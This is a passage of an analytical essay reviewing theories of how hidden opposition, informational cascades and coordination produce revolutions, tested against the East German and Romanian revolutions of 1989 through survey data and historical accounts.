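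In the same model, the revolutionary group puts the most effort into violence in countries where people would already join an uprising if it looked promising enough, because violence achieves nothing where they would stay at home regardless. Historians who find that revolutionary violence often preceded mass revolts, as in Algeria, therefore cannot conclude that it caused them.

If rulers learn from turnout how much opposition they face, protests should sway them less when they already know. In *Unsurprising Protests?*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, Johansen (2025) argues that autocracies with seemingly democratic institutions learn about the opposition beforehand and so can withstand larger protests without making concessions.

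Lohmann's account works best where citizens are unsure about their government. A woman who has queued for meat for twenty years already knows that the shops are empty, but she may be unsure about things that officials can conceal, such as police torture or stolen votes, and about whether other people blame the government or the weather for the shortages. To support Lohmann's account over Kuran's, a historian would need to find contented people who turned against the regime because of the size of a crowd, since frightened people who found the courage to protest would fit either account.

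### How people can come to ignore their own experience

Lohmann borrowed the phrase "informational cascade" from economists who were trying to explain fads. They use it more narrowly than the everyday sense of people joining one after another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which people do best to act the same way whatever their own private information. For example, a patient may refuse a good kidney because the patients ahead of him in the queue refused it.

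Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt a new product. Each has a private hint about whether it is good, and each hint is right 70 percent of the time. People see what the others did but not their hints. Ann's hint is favourable, so she adopts. If Bob's hint is also favourable, he adopts too. If it is unfavourable, it cancels out Ann's, and he tosses a coin. Suppose he adopts. Even if Carol's own hint is unfavourable, the product is still slightly more likely to be good than bad, at about 57 percent, so she adopts. She would have done the same with a favourable hint, so Dan, the next in line, learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him.

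With hints of this quality, the whole line settles on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time, although a committee that pooled everyone's hints would almost never be wrong. The agreement is also fragile because it rests on what two people did. A single public report no more reliable than one person's hint would be enough to make Dan consult his own hint again.

Applied to politics, this explains silence better than it explains revolt. On a street where nobody complains, each resident may conclude that his own bad experience was exceptional. He sincerely doubts his own evidence, so he isn't falsifying a preference and might well vote for the regime in a secret ballot. A modest piece of news could then turn the residents against the regime, although few of them had been pretending to support it.

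Silence under a dictatorship is poor evidence of contentment, and everyone knows it. Ann's choice informed Bob because she was free to refuse, but when people can lose their jobs for complaining, their neighbours will not infer much from their silence. Information cascades in the strict sense are therefore more likely where dissent is fairly safe, or on questions that the police don't care about.

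### Knowing that other people know

The coordination account assumes people already think the regime is bad. Each would join a revolt that was going to succeed but not one that was going to fail. Staying at home is therefore sensible if everybody expects everybody else to stay at home, and joining is sensible if everybody expects a revolt. The regime and the people can be the same in both cases.

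Michael Chwe showed that such people may fail to act even when each knows that enough others are willing. In his work on communication networks, published in 1999 and 2000, he imagined four people, each of whom will rebel only if at least three of the four do. Each knows how willing their own friends are and who is friends with whom. Suppose the friendships form a square. Eva and Hana, at opposite corners, are both friends with Filip and Jan but have never met each other.

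Eva knows that she, Filip and Jan are willing, which makes three. But Filip doesn't know about Jan, and Eva doesn't know about Hana. As far as Eva knows, Hana might be unwilling, in which case Filip knows of only two possible rebels, himself and Eva, and will stay at home. Eva can't rely on Jan either, for the same reason. So she stays at home, and since the other three are in the same position, nobody rebels.

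Now suppose that Eva, Filip and Jan all know one another, and Hana knows only Filip. There are still four friendships, but Eva, Filip and Jan each know that all three are willing, that the others know it, and so on. This common knowledge lets them rebel together. Society as a whole has no more information than before, but the information now overlaps among the right people.

Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) uses this idea to explain why societies spend so much on public ceremonies. Repeating a speech or a dance many times gives each listener little new information, but it assures everyone present that the others have taken it in. People seated in an inward-facing circle can watch one another's faces as well as the performer. Chwe applies the same reasoning to advertising. When people want a product only if others buy it, its advertisers pay extra for broadcasts such as the Super Bowl,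 because viewers know that many others are watching. A dictator's parade works the same way, because each spectator sees the crowd comply and knows that the crowd has seen him comply.

Lohmann's and Chwe's models differ on whether a disappointing turnout damages a movement. In Lohmann's model it does. In Chwe's, as Bueno de Mesquita points out, more information always helps coordination, even the information that some people are reluctant, because the rest then know whom they can count on. A small but very public march can therefore help scholars tell which mechanism is at work. If the people who came hold together and return the next week, the march mainly helped them find one another. If sympathisers who stayed at home become more content with the government, they took the low turnout as evidence in its favour.

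*Communication Technology and Protest* (Little, 2016) draws a similar distinction between learning from social media how much dissatisfaction there is and learning when, where and how a protest will happen. Publicising grievances can increase protest, but it can also reduce it if people discover that the regime is more popular than they had thought. Details of time and place seem unlikely to discourage people in the same way. Researchers have difficulty separating the two effects because most calls to protest contain both kinds of information, and a call's popularity also shows how many people are angry.

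### Attacking a regime of unknown strength

A theory in which the same country may revolt or stay quiet, depending only on what people expect, cannot predict which will happen. Economists partly solved this problem with global games, models in which each person has a slightly different impression of how strong the regime is. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) gives a simple version.

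Let the regime's strength be the share of the population that would have to attack in order to bring it down. A citizen who joins a successful attack gains 1, less a cost c that attackers pay whether they succeed or not. If everybody knew the regime's strength exactly, any regime with a strength between 0 and 1 could either survive or fall. With blurred impressions the reasoning goes differently:

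- People with the most unfavourable impressions of the regime's strength will attack almost whatever others do, and people with the most favourable will not attack at all. In between there is a cut-off impression, at which a person is indifferent.
- He is indifferent only if he thinks the chance that the regime will fall is exactly c.
- Because errors in either direction are equally likely, it follows that when the regime is exactly at its breaking point, a share 1 − c of the people have impressions worse than the cut-off and attack.
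- The regime breaks when the share attacking equals its strength. So regimes weaker than 1 − c fall, and stronger ones survive.

If attacking costs 0.6, regimes with a strength below 0.4 fall. A regime with a strength of 0.45 survives, although fewer than half its people could overthrow it together. If the cost drops to 0.5, perhaps because the police have become slower to shoot, the same regime falls, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Committed rebels, who will attack regardless, also raise the breaking point. If they form a share a of the population, it becomes 1 − c(1 − a). At a cost of 0.6, committed rebels making up a tenth of the population raise it from 0.4 to 0.46, which is enough to bring down the regime at 0.45.

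In a game like this, an opposition leader can't start a revolution by announcing that the time has come, because people act on their own impressions of the regime's strength. He has to change those impressions or what people stand to lose by joining. Lukyanov and Makhmudova find that when a regime is on the brink, more propaganda doesn't help it, while its opponents' propaganda helps them most. They assume that citizens take both kinds at face value, which is rather implausible for people who have watched state television for years.

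The theory gives a single answer only if people's private impressions are also precise compared with what they all know in common. Live television pictures of a full square add to that common knowledge. If the pictures are vivid enough, people are again guessing how everyone else will interpret them, and the outcome depends on those expectations. The theory is therefore more reliable about slow changes in a quiet country than about the day crowds appear.

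### Latent opponents in a calm country

Schweighofer-Kodritsch, Huck and Humphreys (2025), in *Political salience and regime resilience*, return to Kuran's kind of citizen, who weighs his convictions against the danger of ending up on the losing side. They ask what happens when people start to care more about politics without wanting anything different. Each citizen has a number e, which is positive if he would like the regime gone and negative if he would like it to stay. If a share m of the country attacks, the attack succeeds with probability p(m). A surviving regime imposes a punishment D on those who attacked it, and a victorious opposition imposes a punishment A on those who defended the regime. A citizen attacks if

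σe + (1 − σ)[A·p(m) − D(1 − p(m))] ≥ 0

The first part is the satisfaction of acting on his convictions. The second is the punishment he expects for defending the regime minus the punishment he expects for attacking it. The weight σ, between 0 and 1, is political salience, or how much people care about acting on their convictions compared with avoiding punishment. A citizen is bandwagoning if he acts against his convictions because he expects the other side to win.

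Suppose that 40 percent of a country would like the regime gone, that convictions are spread evenly from −1 to ⅔, that the chance of success equals the share attacking, and that the regime's punishment is 1 and the opposition's is 3. With a salience of 0.2, an attack has to reach about 23 percent of the population before it can grow on its own. If salience rises to 0.5, that tipping point falls to about 14 percent. The country looks equally calm in both cases because nobody is attacking. The 40 percent are latent opponents who are bandwagoning with the government, but at the higher salience a smaller attack is enough to set them off. Once an attack passes the tipping point, fear comes to push people toward joining it, and the 60 percent who prefer the regime end up attacking it as well.

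If the punishments are swapped, with 3 from the regime and 1 from the opposition, the result reverses. The tipping point rises from about 79 percent of the population at a salience of 0.2 to the whole population at 0.5. An attack that large would need the regime's own supporters to desert out of fear, and they are less willing to do that the more they care about their convictions. At still higher salience, everyone acts on their convictions and the two camps oppose each other openly.

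Schweighofer-Kodritsch and colleagues have in mind democracies threatened by would-be autocrats, but the formula fits any regime. *When Caring More About Politics Makes Democracy More Fragile* (2026), a blog post from a research network to which they belong, concludes that calm is poor evidence of resilience. In Kuran's account, people become braver because they have more company or because the penalties have changed. In this model, they can also become braver because a scandal or a funeral has made politics matter more to them, and no poll about what people want would show the change.

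### When moderates start the revolution

In Kuran's model, and in others where people can only support or oppose the regime, those who hate it most always come out first. Michaeli and Spiro (2017) object in *The dynamics of revolutions* that this often doesn't happen. They point out that moderate liberals and moderate conservatives began the Egyptian protests of 2011, while the Muslim Brotherhood and the Salafis, the regime's harshest critics, joined last. Moderates or party insiders also began many of the revolts against communism in Eastern Europe. Iran in 1978 fits the older models better, since Khomeini's followers were fierce from the start.

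Their solution is to let people choose how far to dissent. A person whose real opinion is t expresses a position s, and the regime's position is R. She chooses s to make this loss as small as possible:

|s − t|^α + K|s − R|^β

The first term is her discomfort at saying something she doesn't believe, and the second is her punishment for departing from the official line. K is the regime's strength, which falls as dissent spreads. The exponents α and β describe how discomfort and punishment grow with distance. The interesting case has α below 1, meaning small compromises of principle hurt nearly as much as large ones, and β above 1, meaning the regime tolerates mild criticism but harshly punishes radical criticism.

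With α = ½, β = 2, K = 1.5 and a regime at 0, a moderate critic at 0.5 suffers a punishment of 0.38 if she says exactly what she thinks and a discomfort of 0.71 if she says nothing, so she speaks. An extremist at 1.5 would suffer a punishment of 3.4 for speaking candidly and a discomfort of 1.2 for staying silent, and he does best to express a position of only about 0.14. The revolution therefore begins with the moderates. As their dissent weakens the regime, K falls, and when it drops below 0.5 the extremist says everything he thinks.

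In the same example, a popular reform can start a revolt. If the regime moves from 0 to 0.9, the extremist at 1.5 is only 0.6 away from it. His loss is now 0.54 if he speaks with full candour and 0.77 if he stays silent, so he speaks out against a government that has just moved much closer to his own opinion. Michaeli and Spiro apply this to Mikhail Gorbachev's perestroika, the Soviet reforms of the late 1980s. Kuran argued that reform is dangerous because it weakens controls, but here the controls have stayed the same.

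The order in which Egyptians joined may have other explanations. The Muslim Brotherhood was large and had long experience of mass arrests, and its leaders had more to lose from a failed protest than a group of young liberals did. Differences in risk could keep extremists at home even if nobody's discomfort behaved as the formula requires. The objection is also compatible with hidden preferences, since the extremist at 1.5 is falsifying his more heavily than anyone. But it weakens the idea that a ruler can measure the danger by watching his worst enemies. It also gives some support to Lohmann, because onlookers would learn most from a revolt that moderates begin.

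### Did people have a hidden preference at all?

All the models so far assume that each person has a stable opinion about what he wants, whether or not he shows it. Several scholars who studied authoritarian countries through interviews, popular culture and private papers have given reasons to doubt this.

Alexei Yurchak, an anthropologist who grew up in Leningrad, wrote about the last Soviet generation in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006). Many people told him that they had never imagined the Soviet system could end, yet when it did they found they were somehow ready for it. Yurchak argues that after Stalin's death nobody had the authority to rewrite official language, so speeches, reports and resolutions settled into fixed formulas that officials copied from one another. People had to reproduce the form exactly, but its meaning in practice became open. Members of the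 Komsomol, the communist youth league, raised their hands for resolutions they had not listened to. Their votes kept the meeting running and let them get on with lives they often found meaningful, with friends, books, science or rock music, but did not express an opinion about the resolution.

Yurchak objects to theories, including Havel's, in which people hide their true selves in public and reveal them only in private. One Komsomol secretary in his book, whom he calls Andrei, rushed through the pointless parts of the job. He also believed in communist ideals, took pride in projects he thought worthwhile, and organised rock concerts that his superiors viewed with suspicion. Andrei would no doubt have marked a secret ballot if a researcher had given him one in 1982, but his answer would not necessarily have recorded a judgement he already held, or predicted what he did in 1991. On Yurchak's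 account, when Gorbachev's government allowed people to discuss the official formulas openly, the formulas stopped working, and people came to see their own past differently as they read and talked.

Kuran's warning about testimony applies here, because people who adapted well to two systems have reasons to remember themselves as neither believers nor liars. Yurchak partly guards against this by using letters and diaries from the period as well as later interviews. His subjects are also mostly educated city people, so we may learn little from them about miners or collective farmers.

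Political scientist Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), based on fieldwork in Syria, presents a different challenge. Officials under President Hafez al-Assad credited him with implausible gifts, such as being the country's "premier pharmacist". Wedeen found that hardly anyone believed these claims, and that the officials making them did not seem to expect belief. Syrians had to act "as if" they revered him. Making people repeat obvious nonsense showed them how much the regime could make them do, and it made each of them slightly complicit.

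She describes a visiting officer who ordered a group of soldiers to recount their dreams. A young soldier, M, said he had dreamed of the officer's mother as a prostitute, while the others described glorious visions of the president. The others beat M, and the army discharged him. Everyone present knew the dreams were invented, and M's offence was breaking the rule that everyone plays along.

Wedeen agrees with Kuran that public praise was insincere, but her evidence counts against the idea that insincerity survives because people are deceived about one another. Syrians exchanged jokes about the cult and recognised the hints in cartoons and television comedies, so they had a good idea that others saw through it too, yet the regime stood for decades. Lohmann's account and information cascades both require people to be in doubt about something, and there seems to have been little doubt here.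 Coordination and fear explain Syria better. Jokes between friends don't create common knowledge in Chwe's strict sense, because nobody learns from them what strangers would do on a given Friday.

In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), the sociologist Charles Kurzman finds that none of the usual explanations of the events of 1978 and 1979, from economic trouble to the shah's lapses in repression, would have let anyone predict them. Iranians were confused. They asked friends and relatives whether they meant to march, and revised their own plans according to the answers. They joined in large numbers once the movement looked viable, and their joining made it viable. In what he calls an anti-explanation, Kurzman concludes that when routines break down, people don't know how they will act, so no fact about them beforehand determines what they will do.

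Much of this resembles Kuran's model, in which people also look to see who else is coming. But Kuran treats the threshold as something a person has, even if nobody can observe it, while for Kurzman it changes with the latest rumour. Kurzman's evidence is stronger against fixed thresholds than against fixed preferences, since a man may be certain that he hates the Shah but unsure whether he will march tomorrow. Kurzman also doubts, though, that people had fixed preferences about what should replace the Shah. In early 1978 few Iranians had a clear idea of what an Islamic republic would be, and it is hard to see how the rest could have been concealing a wish for one.

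Wendy Pearlman, a political scientist, interviewed displaced Syrians about the uprising of 2011. *Moral Identity and Protest Cascades in Syria* (Pearlman 2016) argues that the first protesters do more than make it safer to join, because watching them can change bystanders' motives. Bystanders may want to act in a way they can respect in themselves, or to feel the joy they see in the protesters. When the security forces beat or kill protesters, bystanders may feel obliged to share the burden. In Kuran's terms, the value of integrity rises while the danger stays the same or gets worse. That would explain why repression sometimes swells a crowd, which a model with a fixed value of integrity can't easily explain. However, Pearlman's interviewees had fled the war, and many had lost a great deal to the regime, so they had good reason to remember their motives as moral ones.

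In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran extends his idea of knowledge falsification to argue that private preferences can change over time, as ideas people once dared not express eventually stop occurring to them. Hidden opposition therefore shrinks over generations, and a regime that has silenced its critics for seventy years may have fewer of them than one that has done so for ten. On this view, treating preferences as fixed is a simplification for events that last days or weeks. Yurchak and Kurzman reject it even for those events, because in their accounts people change most during those weeks.

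### Two experiments on what other people think

Interviews can't settle whether a crowd reveals preferences or creates them, but experimenters can change what people believe about others and observe the effects. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands strongly influenced whether their wives took jobs. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. Each man stated privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room had said yes. About 87 percent said yes, but roughly three-quarters underestimated the level of agreement in their own session.

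The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives, and 6 percent had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent. The difference in how many wives had such jobs was small and could have been due to chance.

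This result fits Kuran well. The information changed what the men thought their neighbours would think. It can hardly have changed their own views, since most of them already approved. It also didn't create common knowledge, because a man who learned the figure couldn't tell which of the others had learned it too. But these men faced their neighbours' disapproval, not the secret police, and each could sign up without waiting for anyone else. The experiment shows that correcting people's mistakes about others can lead them to do things they had been holding back from, but not that the same correction would bring a crowd out to face armed soldiers.

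*Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) favours the other side. In four surveys in Russia, the researchers randomly varied what respondents read about President Vladimir Putin's popularity, which significantly changed measured support for him. Kuran's account offers a simple reason, which is that people feel safer admitting they dislike a ruler when they hear he is losing support.

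To test whether the news had only made people more willing to speak openly, the researchers combined it with list experiments, in which respondents report only how many items on a list they agree with and so never disclose a view of Putin. If that were the only effect, open answers would have changed and the list results would have stayed much the same. The analysis indicated that the change in support was genuine. Some Russians apparently liked Putin partly because they thought other people did.

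The surveys don't show why. Some respondents may have taken his popularity as evidence that he governed well, much as Lohmann's onlookers learn from a crowd. Others may have wanted to agree with their compatriots. List experiments also give imprecise estimates, and a sentence in a questionnaire is a poor substitute for weeks of news about strikes and defections. But if the finding holds outside surveys, a ruler's support can collapse even if nobody hid their views, because each person who stops supporting him gives the others one less reason to support him. Even a perfectly secret poll a month earlier would have shown that he was popular.

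## Does hidden opposition explain Eastern Europe in 1989?

The Russian experiments suggest that a ruler's support could collapse even if nobody had been hiding their views. Eastern Europe is a good place to check whether this usually happens, because Kuran made it his main case and a state institute in East Germany had surveyed young people's political beliefs since 1970. If hidden opposition explains 1989, many people must have disliked their governments before the marches began and joined because they saw others marching. The rival explanations are the Soviet Union, the economy, the rulers' loss of nerve, and emigration.

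### From the Hungarian border to the Berlin Wall

In June 1953 about 500,000 East Germans rose against the government, and Soviet tanks crushed the revolt. Officials announced 25 deaths, but *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) cites archives, opened after German unification, which suggest that hundreds may have died. According to Lohmann, mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989. Anyone thinking of protesting had reason to expect Moscow to use force again.

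Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, gradually removed this threat. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every nation must be free to choose its own system, but East Europeans couldn't tell whether he meant it until somebody tried. The Poles tried first, and their communists lost a partly free election on 4 June 1989. In August the opposition began forming a government. The communist leader Mieczysław Rakowski wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had told him by telephone that a return to martial law was impossible. The British historian Timothy Garton Ash quotes the entry in a 2009 essay for The New York Review of Books.

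Hungary's reforming communists had meanwhile begun to dismantle the fence along their border with Austria. On 11 September they let East German holidaymakers cross it, and tens of thousands reached West Germany within weeks. When the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, asked Gorbachev about the Hungarians' decision, Gorbachev replied, "The Hungarians are a good people." Thousands more East Germans camped in the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague until their government let them leave by train.

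People in Leipzig, East Germany's second city, had for years gathered on Mondays to pray for peace at St Nicholas Church. On 25 September several thousand of them marched through the centre afterwards. Estimates of the later crowds vary by tens of thousands, but most put the march of 2 October at up to 20,000, that of 9 October at about 70,000 and that of 16 October at over 100,000. On the last two Mondays of October well over 200,000 people came. Turnout peaked on 6 November at more than 300,000, in a city of little more than half a million. East Berlin had a larger demonstration two days earlier, but Lohmann points out that no city had a higher turnout for its size that autumn than Leipzig.

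The march in Leipzig on 9 October could have ended in bloodshed. The authorities had assembled 8,000 police, soldiers and secret policemen, and had told hospitals to prepare beds. People in the city knew about the massacre in Beijing that June. That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur, three local party officials and two other well-known citizens issued an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers carried across the city. Most accounts credit the decision not to shoot to the acting local party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, who telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer and ordered his men to hold back. Egon Krenz, who oversaw security in the party leadership, later claimed the credit.

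Krenz replaced the long-time leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October. On 9 November a party spokesman mistakenly told journalists that new rules for travel to the West applied immediately. At about half past ten that night a trusted presenter on West German television announced that the gates in the Berlin Wall were wide open. They weren't, but East Berliners believed him and went to the crossings in such numbers that the guards opened them.

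This sequence looks like a cascade. Turnout more than tripled from each Monday to the next in the first three weeks, and on the night the Wall opened, people made a false belief about what was happening true by acting on it. *Who were 'the people'?*, by the sociologist Dale, quotes a demonstrator who walked into the Leipzig crowd alone and began to shout with the others, quietly at first. He saw the police "but felt no fear". But turnout grew by the largest proportion on 9 October, when people had most reason to expect to be shot. Kuran's model can accommodate this if people expected enough others to join them to outweigh the danger. But the jump would also fit Pearlman's account of Syria, in which the threat of violence itself gives bystanders a reason to come.

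### What young East Germans wrote down in secret

The Central Institute for Youth Research, the state institute that ran the surveys, was in Leipzig too. According to Lohmann, it usually polled more than a thousand people at a time, in writing and in groups so that nobody could trace an answer. It chose them at random within large units such as factories and school districts, which falls short of a representative sample. Kuran uses its figures on belief in Marxism-Leninism, the official doctrine. These are the answers apprentices gave, in percent:

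| Year | Identify strongly | With reservations | Hardly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 46 | 40 | 14 |
| 1979 | 33 | 49 | 18 |
| 1981 (men only) | 28 | 50 | 22 |
| 1985 (men only) | 14 | 40 | 46 |
| 1988 | 13 | 46 | 41 |
| May 1989 | 9 | 35 | 56 |
| October 1989 | 6 | 32 | 62 |

University students, whom the state selected partly for their politics, lost faith later. In May 1989, 35 percent of them still identified strongly with the doctrine, and only 19 percent identified with it hardly or not at all.

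Young people behaved quite differently in public. The Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen, a civic education agency, describes television pictures of cheerful youngsters waving to Honecker at a parade in East Germany's fortieth year. Almost 80 percent of people aged 14 to 25 belonged to the official youth organisation. Yet in the spring of that year, 53 percent of apprentices told the institute that they identified hardly or not at all with the ruling party, and only 10 percent identified strongly. This is the gap between public and private opinion that Kuran's theory depends on.

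The official election results exaggerate the gap. In the local elections of May 1989, the government claimed that almost 99 percent of voters had approved its list of candidates. In the first free election, ten months later, the renamed ruling party won about 16 percent. But officials had falsified the May count, and a court later convicted Hans Modrow, the party chief in Dresden, of taking part in the fraud. So officials invented some of the public support that citizens appeared to express.

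Disbelief in Marxism-Leninism is also weaker evidence of opposition than it looks. The institute's researchers thought that apprentices mostly found the doctrine abstract and useless in daily life, though they could repeat it in examinations. Many of them may have been bored by politics, like the shopkeeper in Havel's street. Answers to the question about the ruling party are closer to votes in a secret ballot, but people can dislike a party and still prefer keeping it to the upheaval of removing it.

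The surveys also show that much of the discontent was new. In 1984 half the apprentices fully agreed that socialism would triumph throughout the world, but by May 1988 only a tenth did. The share who felt strongly attached to East Germany fell from 51 percent in 1985 to 18 percent in October 1988. Among young party members, the share who identified strongly with their party fell from 81 percent in 1986 to 48 percent in spring 1989. These figures contradict a popular version of the theory, in which East Germans had loathed their government for forty years and merely lost their fear. They fit Kuran's own version better, because in it private preferences can shift for years and bring a country close to its tipping point without any visible change in the street.

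The last two rows of the table are evidence against the idea that respondents had always been hostile and only became more honest. Open dissent became much safer between May and October 1989, so if fear had been keeping many respondents from answering honestly, rejection should have risen sharply, but it rose by only six points. The test is rough, because the institute asked different apprentices each time and some may have answered before the great marches. The change was much larger on another question. The share of tenth-grade pupils in Leipzig who disapproved of how the state used its power rose from 49 percent in 1988 to 85 percent in late October 1989. Either pupils had become bolder, or they were angry about what they had just seen the police do.

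People's ideas about what should replace the old order do seem to have formed during the events, as Yurchak and Kurzman would expect. In another of the institute's surveys, the share of pupils who felt entirely like citizens of East Germany fell from 72 percent in November 1989 to 44 percent by February 1990. Many people hoped for a better socialism in the weeks after Honecker fell, but in March most voted for parties that promised rapid union with West Germany. A secret ballot in the summer of 1989 might have shown a majority against the government, but it could hardly have shown the majority for unification that appeared the following spring.

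The institute's findings gave the government little warning. German History in Documents and Images' *Der Direktor des Zentralinstituts für Jugendforschung äußert sich zur zunehmenden Entfremdung* (1988) reproduces a paper in which the institute's director, Walter Friedrich, complained that officials embellished their reports to the leadership and passed on information selectively. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, received a franker report from the youth organisation on 9 October 1989, the day of the decisive march. According to commentary published with Aurich (1989), in *Einschätzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR*, the organisation admitted that its influence was sinking and blamed its role as the party's helper. The report still did not recognise the country's deep conflict between generations.

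Ordinary East Germans didn't see the surveys either, and were astonished by what followed. In a poll Kuran cites, the West German Allensbach Institute asked East Germans four months after the Wall opened whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Five percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said that it had taken them completely by surprise. The true share of surprised people was probably even higher, because people tend to remember events as more predictable than they seemed at the time. This surprise is some of the best evidence for Kuran's theory, and also evidence against treating Leipzig as a pure coordination problem, because people who know how much they dislike their government, and know that everyone else does too, should not be so surprised.

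### Why people marched in Leipzig

Lohmann divides the forty-two Monday demonstrations into five cycles, the first covering the thirteen marches from 25 September to 18 December 1989. The later cycles died out slowly, in her view because there was less and less left to reveal about the regime. She also finds that protest was weaker when it was better organised, and notes that other scholars found the same in Italy and West Germany. This fits her model, because onlookers learn little about how everyone else feels from a crowd that an organisation can summon at will.

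The gradual decline of the marches is weak evidence for Lohmann's account. By spring 1990 the Wall was open and East Germans could vote, so the marchers had achieved most of what they wanted, and any theory would predict smaller crowds. The youth surveys also weaken her case. More than half of Leipzig's future marchers of apprentice age had probably rejected the ruling party by May 1989, so few of them needed to see a crowd to learn that the government was bad. They had more to learn about one another's views. Lohmann's mechanism probably mattered more for students and party members, whose disillusionment was recent and incomplete.

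To hear from the marchers themselves, the German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, with Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in November and December 1990 and interviewed 209 members of opposition groups. Opp and his colleagues regard the city as a perfect example of a focal point, an obvious place and time at which people can meet without arranging it. Nobody had to call for a demonstration, because everybody knew that something happened near St Nicholas Church on Mondays after prayers.

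It is harder to explain why anyone would take a risk when a single marcher makes no difference to the outcome. A large share of Opp's respondents said they had expected their own participation to matter, and he concludes that an exaggerated idea of their own influence helps bring people into the streets.

In her review of the book, Lohmann replies that people need no such illusion, and gives an example. Ten people can bring down a regime if at least three of them revolt. Each gains 1 if it falls, and each has a private cost of taking part, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A woman should join if her cost is lower than the chance that exactly two of the other nine will join, since only then does she tip the balance. If p is each person's chance of joining, that chance is 36p²(1 − p)⁷. Because costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of people with costs below it is the same number,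 so in equilibrium

p = 36p²(1 − p)⁷

The solutions are 0, about 0.036 and about 0.28, so people with accurate beliefs may all stay at home, or more than a quarter may be ready to revolt. If everybody overestimates their influence by 10 percent, the solutions become 0, 0.032 and 0.297. Lohmann concludes that Opp is wrong, because revolt doesn't require exaggerated beliefs and because, in the middle equilibrium, such beliefs make people less likely to take part.

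The objection about that equilibrium is weaker than it looks, because the middle solution is a tipping point of the kind in Kuran's model. If people expect slightly more than 3.6 percent to be ready to join, each sees a better chance of tipping the balance, and the share who are ready climbs towards 28 percent. Exaggerated beliefs lower the tipping point, which makes a revolt easier to start, as Opp would expect. The march of 9 October also involved about 70,000 people, not ten. Each had almost no chance of deciding its outcome, so those who marched because they thought they personally mattered were almost certainly overestimating their influence. Lohmann concedes that huge crowds are the real challenge to theories like hers.

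She is more convincing about the survey itself. Opp's team questioned people a year after their side had won, when they risked nothing by answering. She asks whether the same people would have remembered thinking that they could make a difference if the police had crushed the marches. The questions also couldn't distinguish an exaggerated belief from an accurate one. So the survey shows how Leipzigers in late 1990 explained their courage, but it is doubtful evidence of what they thought on 9 October 1989.

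### Romania, from a pastor's eviction to the army's withdrawal

Romania had far less visible opposition than East Germany. *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (Hall, 2000) cites Radio Free Europe figures for June 1989 that list thirteen independent organisations in Bulgaria and two in Romania, neither of which had a publicly known leader. Six former senior communists had criticised the dictator, Nicolae Ceauşescu, in an open letter that spring, and a few writers and journalists had also protested, but hardly anyone followed them. In late November, after the East German and Czechoslovak regimes had given way, a party congress re-elected Ceauşescu unanimously.

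The revolt began in the western city of Timişoara. The Hungarian Reformed Church, under pressure from the state, had ordered an outspoken pastor, László Tökés, to leave his parish by 15 December. On the Sunday before, he asked his congregation to come and witness the eviction peacefully. Members of local Baptist and Pentecostal churches came as well, and by the evening of the 15th over a thousand people had gathered. Many students joined them the next day. On 17 December the protest grew into the largest that Ceauşescu had ever faced, and soldiers and police opened fire, killing almost a hundred people.

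The government's own explanation then spread news of the violence to the rest of the city. Ceauşescu's wife, Elena, sent party officials into the factories to say that drunks, fascists and children had attacked the town and that the police had captured them all. A worker at the Electrobanat factory recalled that many of her colleagues hadn't known the scale of the violence until the official spoke, and that they went back to work wondering where so many fascists had come from. The next day, 19 December, 200 soldiers arrived there to end a strike by the mostly female workforce. The soldiers had expected foreign terrorists but found women shouting for heating and chocolate for their children. On 20 December the army returned to barracks and perhaps 100,000 people, almost a third of the city, filled the centre.

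That evening Ceauşescu denounced the unrest on television, which was how many Romanians first learned of it. The next day he summoned a crowd to central Bucharest to applaud him and had the rally broadcast live. He seems to have remembered August 1968, when he won real popularity by condemning the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. While he spoke, protesters tried to break through the cordon around the square and the police fired tear gas. In the confusion, people who had come to cheer began to shout "Timişoara". The cameras showed Ceauşescu's bewilderment, and nearly three minutes passed before the technicians cut the broadcast.

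Ceaușescu's disrupted rally in Bucharest is the clearest example of Kuran's mechanism in 1989. The people in the square had come to display a public preference for the regime, and some of them changed it as soon as a disturbance gave them cover. The live broadcast made their defiance common knowledge. Crowds in Sibiu and Cluj grew quickly afterwards. That night, television repeated the speech with cheering dubbed over the shouts, but live viewers had already heard them.

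Hidden opposition doesn't explain the events in Bucharest on the morning of 22 December so well. Soldiers had helped to shoot demonstrators overnight. The government announced that the defence minister, whom it called a traitor, had killed himself. Columns of workers were walking towards the centre. An infantry captain withdrew his armoured vehicle from a crossing that led to the main square, and a colonel, apparently after hearing about the minister, removed the vehicles that guarded the party's headquarters. Demonstrators broke in, and Ceauşescu fled from the roof by helicopter. An officer who was inside told an interviewer that the secret police, the Securitate, had plenty of machine guns and would have fired, but that the army's disappearance confused them. Hall thinks that the snap decisions of one or two officers may have decided the outcome.

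It is also unclear whether the soldiers were revealing a secret sympathy. The first army officer in Timişoara to join the revolution publicly insisted that the earlier withdrawal there had been an order. Hall suspects that the generals wanted to get their conscripts away from the crowds before discipline collapsed. But the townspeople took the withdrawal as support and chanted that the army was with them, so a neutral army had the same effect on their expectations as a rebellious one would have.

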